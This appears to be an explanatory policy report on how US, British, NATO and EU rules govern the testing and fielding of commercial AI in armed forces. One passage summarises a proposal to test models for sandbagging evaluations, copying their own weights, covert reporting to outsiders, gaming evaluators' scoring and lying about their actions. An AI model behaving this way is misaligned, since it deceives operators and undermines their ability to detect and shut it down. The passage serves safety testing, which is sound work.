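The rules for fielding a commercial AI component in an armed force depend on what the component does. In the United States, a weapon that picks its own targets usually needs the approval of several senior officials. A chatbot for office work needs a security authorisation. A tool that suggests targets to a human also needs that authorisation, but not the senior officials' approval. Most of the rules call for testing, but few set a standard the results must meet, and hardly any give the operator a right to examine the model.

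### Weapons that select their own targets

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, cites a congressional analyst's reading that this does not require manual control. Under that reading, a person could assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself.

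Three senior officials have to approve such a weapon before formal development. Two of them and one other official then have to approve it before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Under the defence authorisation act for 2026, the department has to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration.

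The directive also calls for realistic testing against opponents who adapt and use practical countermeasures. If developers change the software after operational testing, they must check that its critical safety features still work. The directive does not require the supplier to hand over a model's weights.

The directive covers less than its reputation suggests. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber weapons, mines and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Weapons that engage only targets a person has selected must meet its design and testing requirements but are exempt from the senior review. Supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base are also exempt from that review. A US drone with a guidance kit like those sent to Ukraine would probably be exempt too, because the pilot picks the target. Maven appears to fall outside the directive altogether because it suggests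 targets but does not fire. The chatbot that misread a Chinese ship's cargo also appears to fall outside it, although both systems can influence a decision to use force.

### Security authorisation and the months before ChatGPT

Nearly every US military computer system needs an authorisation to operate. An official reviews evidence that the system protects its data, then accepts the remaining risk on the department's behalf. For commercial cloud services, this evidence typically includes tests by an accredited outside assessor. Independent testing of commercial products is therefore most routine in security.

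Assessors can check who has access, whether logs exist and whether known flaws remain in the code. These checks are useful, as the Army's memo about its network prototype showed, but they reveal little about whether a model's answers are right. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) warns that design and code reviews may also provide little evidence about whether learned components are safe or reliable.

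Little of this process is public, as the addition of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil shows. The Pentagon announced the partnership on 9 February 2026 (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, an OpenAI manager expected ChatGPT to go live on the platform in July (Edwards, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*, 2026). It went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Nobody has said how much of that time was spent on testing, or whether testing caused the delay.

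Preparing a model for the portal requires security testing involving the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, and the National Security Agency, according to a former defence official cited in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The department has not published the attacks used in these tests, the results or the standard for passing, nor has it said whether each new version of ChatGPT goes through the same tests.

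Some limits on use are public. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the portal's models for combat, and Navy guidance prohibits entering personally identifiable or health information. OpenAI says it does not train its public or commercial models on data from the portal. These limits reduce the harm an error or leak can do. But the Navy ordered its organisations to move to the portal by 30 April, so its staff have little choice of another tool for such work.

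### Speed as a requirement

Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, issued on 9 January 2026, states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. It directs the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release and to make this a main criterion when buying them. It also sets up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by law.

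For a narrow tool, 30 days may be too short for a basic test. Suppose the invented navy can establish the true identity of 60 ships a day. It would need 50 days for the 2,995-ship test of the supplier's claim. After 30 days it would have tested 1,800 ships, and even if it found no errors, it could claim only that the failure rate was below about 1.7 in 1,000. If the supplier released a new version every 60 days, a full test of each would leave ten days to use it before the next one arrived. Comparing versions on stored pictures would be quicker, but it would not replace the first test.

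On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so that they can rapidly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Basumallik and colleagues note that it is unclear how this revision fits with the slower assessment process that Congress has ordered.

### What Congress has ordered

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains two main provisions on AI security. Section 1512 requires a policy for all AI systems in the defence department, covering risks such as poisoned data, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store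 or host AI for the department. The department must change its procurement regulations or take similar action to make the framework binding on those companies.

Section 1513 also requires the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, argues that the section gives suppliers a commercial reason to build in security from the start. Whether it does will depend on the contract terms, because a supplier that has to report a known poisoning incident has a stronger duty than one that only has to follow "best practices".

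Section 1533 goes beyond security and creates a team to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), from AGORA, a library of AI laws, requires performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how a model was developed and "time periods for validating" it. That last requirement could become the basis for an expiry date on evidence, though Congress has not said how long a validation should last. The section does not mention access to weights or tests by an independent body. The department may use assessments by other federal agencies.

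The Pentagon's chief AI officer, whose office is also responsible for spreading AI through the department, leads the team. That gives the team expertise, but also a reason to want good results. The framework is due by June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems by January 2028. A model that entered service in January 2026 could have been in use for two years, or already been retired, before anyone has to assess it this way.

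A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and affect an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. If the invented navy's ship-labelling model has 300 users, the navy does not have to assess it, however serious the effects of a wrong label might be. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. A rule based on possible harm alone would cover these systems, but officials would find harm harder to judge than the number of users.

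Section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research. A ban based on origin is easy to enforce, but it would still allow an American model trained on poisoned data. Section 1534 sets up isolated environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting operational systems. Section 1535 orders a committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced AI and report by 31 January 2027, but provides no dedicated staff or budget.

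For the intelligence agencies, Section 6603 separately requires policies for testing AI in common uses, including testing the accuracy and safety of publicly available models on classified networks. It might have covered the tool behind the false report about the Chinese ship if an intelligence agency had run the tool.

Congress has also been working on the act for 2027. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In November Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to settle the act together with defence spending, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports. In early December the outcome still looked uncertain, at least for a proposed command for autonomous warfare, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing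 AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The following are therefore proposals:

- The Senate bill would write the review of autonomous weapons and AI into law, with requirements for validation and testing, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports, according to Breaking Defense (2026).
- The House bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework to speed up the authorisation and deployment of models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.
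- Both bills would make "government purpose rights" the default in defence contracts. Such rights generally let the government use technical data and software, and share them with other contractors, for its own purposes.

The last proposal could give operators more access. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House version covers all technical data and software under a contract unless the parties prove otherwise, while the Senate version covers only noncommercial products and services. So a navy that licensed a commercial ship model would probably gain nothing from the Senate version. Under the House version, a supplier could still argue that the model's weights are neither technical data nor software.

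The Senate bill would limit autonomous weapons, but it also largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of them and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because many members distrusted the services' tests of their own weapons. The director reports to both the secretary of defence and Congress. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it completes operational testing, and the contractor's staff may take part only in roles they would also have in combat. This is the strongest American requirement for independent testing, but a subscription to a language model would not normally count as a major weapons programme.

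In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the cuts removed redundant and non-essential work and would save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties, and a smaller staff might perform them well if other testers supplied good data. But AI creates more work for testers because it changes often and fails in unfamiliar ways. The office had issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems only five months earlier, in December 2024.

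Congress has since protected part of this capability through Section 1507 of the 2026 act, which bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams and red teams that support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a certification. These teams know how to attack a network, but they would need different skills to search for a paint pattern that fools a camera.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2023 that the department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. In December 2025 it examined weapons testing more broadly and recommended that the department update its policies to support faster, more iterative development. This would suit AI, since each update to an AI system needs some new evidence. But faster testing requires people to run the tests and judge the results, and the main independent testing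 office has half as many staff as before.

The command for autonomous warfare raises a similar problem. The Senate bill would give this new drone command some authority over both testing and buying, a committee staff member told Breaking Defense. Putting users and testers together can shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but it can also leave the testers working for a commander who wants the product.

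### Two sets of recommendations

The National Academies committee that advised the Air Force in 2023 concluded that AI requires reassessing all testing policies, processes and procedures, for whole systems as well as their AI components. It called for hands-on leadership and did not consider the problem insurmountable.

The Pentagon has partly moved in the direction the committee advised. Besides the manual on operational testing, it published a guidebook on developmental testing of AI in 2025, and section 1533 now requires a common framework. None of this proves that the committee's advice was the cause. The reassessment the committee wanted is also much broader than new guidance, and the cuts to the test office make it harder to carry out.

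Pistillo and Stix addressed the risk that a model pursues goals its operator did not intend and hides this. Besides the sabotage and hidden access described earlier, they would test whether a model:

- deliberately performs badly in an evaluation;
- tries to copy its own weights to another computer;
- reports information to outsiders without telling the user;
- exploits the way evaluators score it;
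- lies about its actions or abilities.

They would also attack the controls around the model to see whether an operator could still detect bad behaviour and shut it down. These tests would begin in a controlled setting and continue under realistic conditions, first with unclassified material and few permissions, then with higher stakes. If a worrying behaviour appeared, the model would return to the controlled setting for further study.

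Pistillo and Stix's most practical proposal is to write the tests into prototype agreements, a flexible form of contract outside the usual procurement rules, and award a production contract only if the model passes. The Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under such agreements in mid-2025. This condition would give a supplier a reason to cooperate before the operator depended on its product.

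No public document shows that the Pentagon has adopted this condition. The law does not list the tests as part of the framework under section 1533, but the team could include them because it may add any elements it considers appropriate. Under the House bill for 2027, prototype projects would be judged by performance, speed and how well they fit a needed capability. Good behaviour under attack could count as performance, but the criteria do not guarantee that it would.

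### Britain, NATO, Europe and aviation

Britain's JSP 936, the defence ministry's directive on dependable AI, makes senior officials responsible for AI risks and requires the most serious cases to go to ministers. Project teams must manage a system's risks throughout its life and obtain evidence from suppliers through their contracts. The directive gives them no general right to a model's weights and does not create a separate body to test AI.

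NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under the reliability principle, an AI application should have a clearly defined use and be tested for safety and security within that use throughout its life. The principle is a political commitment that allies apply through their own procedures, so endorsing it does not by itself make a country's testing adequate.

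Most NATO members, including Britain, also have to review the legality of new weapons under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. A reviewer needs to know how a weapon behaves, so unreliable test evidence can undermine the legal conclusion. The treaty does not specify how a state should test an AI model.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company supplies them. A company that sells a general-purpose model to civilians still has duties under the Act, including technical documentation and, for the most capable models, adversarial testing. A European navy could ask its supplier for this material, but the tests would cover general risks rather than naval conditions such as winter fog.

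Aviation engineers are writing a more demanding standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It describes how to develop machine-learning components for aircraft with the evidence an authority needs to approve them, covering the data, the training and the finished model. The first edition concentrates on models that do not learn in service. It was still a draft in 2025, so a buyer should check for a final edition before making it a contract requirement. A company that adapts an existing commercial model may struggle to comply, because it may not know what went into the original training.

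The table compares what each rule demands.

| Rule | Access to the model | Evidence from the supplier | Independent testing | Retesting after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Not specified | Senior review of some weapons; independent operational tests for major programmes | Yes |
| US security authorisation | Not to the weights | Security documents | Often, for cloud services | After significant changes |
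| January 2026 strategy | No | No | No | No; new models within 30 days |
| Section 1533 of the 2026 act | Left to the framework | Development documents | Not required | Validation periods still to be set |
| JSP 936 (Britain) | No general right | Yes, through contracts | No separate body | Yes, as part of managing the system through its life |
| NATO principles | No | Not specified | Left to NATO and national procedures | Testing throughout the life of the system |
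| EU AI Act, purely military use | No | No | No | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft in 2025) | Evidence from inside the training process | Yes | Review by the approving authority | Yes |

An operator who wants access to the weights has to negotiate for it before signing the contract, while other suppliers are still competing.

### Field quickly and learn in use

Supporters of rapid fielding say that delay harms soldiers. An official told Vincent that "wartime speed" lets the department experiment and deploy "faster than our adversaries can adapt". On this view, laboratory tests will never reproduce a war, users will find faults that testers would miss, and existing methods make mistakes too.

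The department told Congress that nine writers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, work that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, Military Times reports. That is a large saving if the order was as good, but the figures come from the organisation promoting the tool and do not include the number of errors in the order.

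The main difficulty is that people can learn only from errors they notice. If a model misses a hidden launcher, nobody may find out, and an enemy who discovers a way to fool it has good reason to save the trick for the first day of a war. Supporters can reply that earlier testing might have missed the trick too, and that a force experienced with the tool will repair it sooner. They can also start with low-stakes work, as GenAI.mil does. This reply is convincing for office documents, where a reader can correct a mistake, but much weaker for targeting, where the first mistake may kill people.

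### Independent evidence first

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that the race for AI should not lower the safety thresholds that other critical systems must meet. People who hold this position argue that somebody with no stake in the result should judge the evidence before lives depend on it, because the supplier wants to sell and the programme office wants its project to succeed.

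Opponents answer that such evidence may arrive too late to matter. The framework under section 1533 is due 18 months after the act became law, while companies release new frontier models many times a year. A strict rule could leave a force with an older, worse model or no model at all.

The defenders' best reply is that much of the delay comes from a shortage of testers, which governments can fix. Governments can also match the evidence they require to the risk, requiring little before a chatbot drafts travel forms and much more before a model helps select targets. But even a well-funded independent team cannot rule out well-hidden backdoors or very rare failures by testing alone.

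The two camps disagree about whether a test would save more lives than the delay would lose, and an invented example shows how the answer can change. Suppose a new tool would save 2 lives a month and a test would delay it by 6 months, so the delay would lose 12 lives. There is a 10% chance that the tool has a serious fault, which would kill 50 people before anyone noticed, and the test has a 50% chance of finding it. On average the test would save 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 lives, fewer than the delay would lose, so the force should field the tool immediately. If an enemy could exploit the fault to kill 500 people, the test would save 25 lives on average and be worth the delay. In practice officials rarely know any of these numbers well, but people who object to the delay should be able to estimate how many lives it would lose, and people who demand a test should be able to say what it is likely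 to find.

### Approve narrow uses, for a limited time

A third group would approve a system only for a stated use and would let the approval lapse unless someone renewed the evidence. Kapusta and colleagues come close to this position. They define assurance only within a system's scope and make it depend on continued work, including new checks at intervals or after particular events. NATO's principle of defined uses is also consistent with this position. Limiting a tool's use reduces the harm that a fault can do, even if no test finds it.

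Commanders may object that war can force them to use a system outside the terms of its certificate. A ship model approved for northern waters may be the only one available when the fleet sails south, and the evidence supporting its approval may expire in the middle of a campaign. Narrow limits also remove much of the value of a language model, which staff like because it can help with many tasks.

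Supporters can answer that the system need not be switched off when its approval expires. A named officer could extend the approval, record the reason and warn the crew that the evidence no longer matches the conditions. The commander could keep using the system outside its tested limits but would have to take responsibility for doing so. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 already works somewhat like this.

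The workload is a harder problem. A force with 200 approved uses and six-month approvals would have to make 400 renewal decisions a year. If the Pentagon's operational test office took on all of them, its 46 people would each have to handle almost nine a year on top of their existing work. The force could set longer periods for low-risk uses and automate some of the checks. Otherwise it would have to hire more testers or approve fewer uses, because renewing approvals without looking at new evidence would defeat the purpose of the expiry date.
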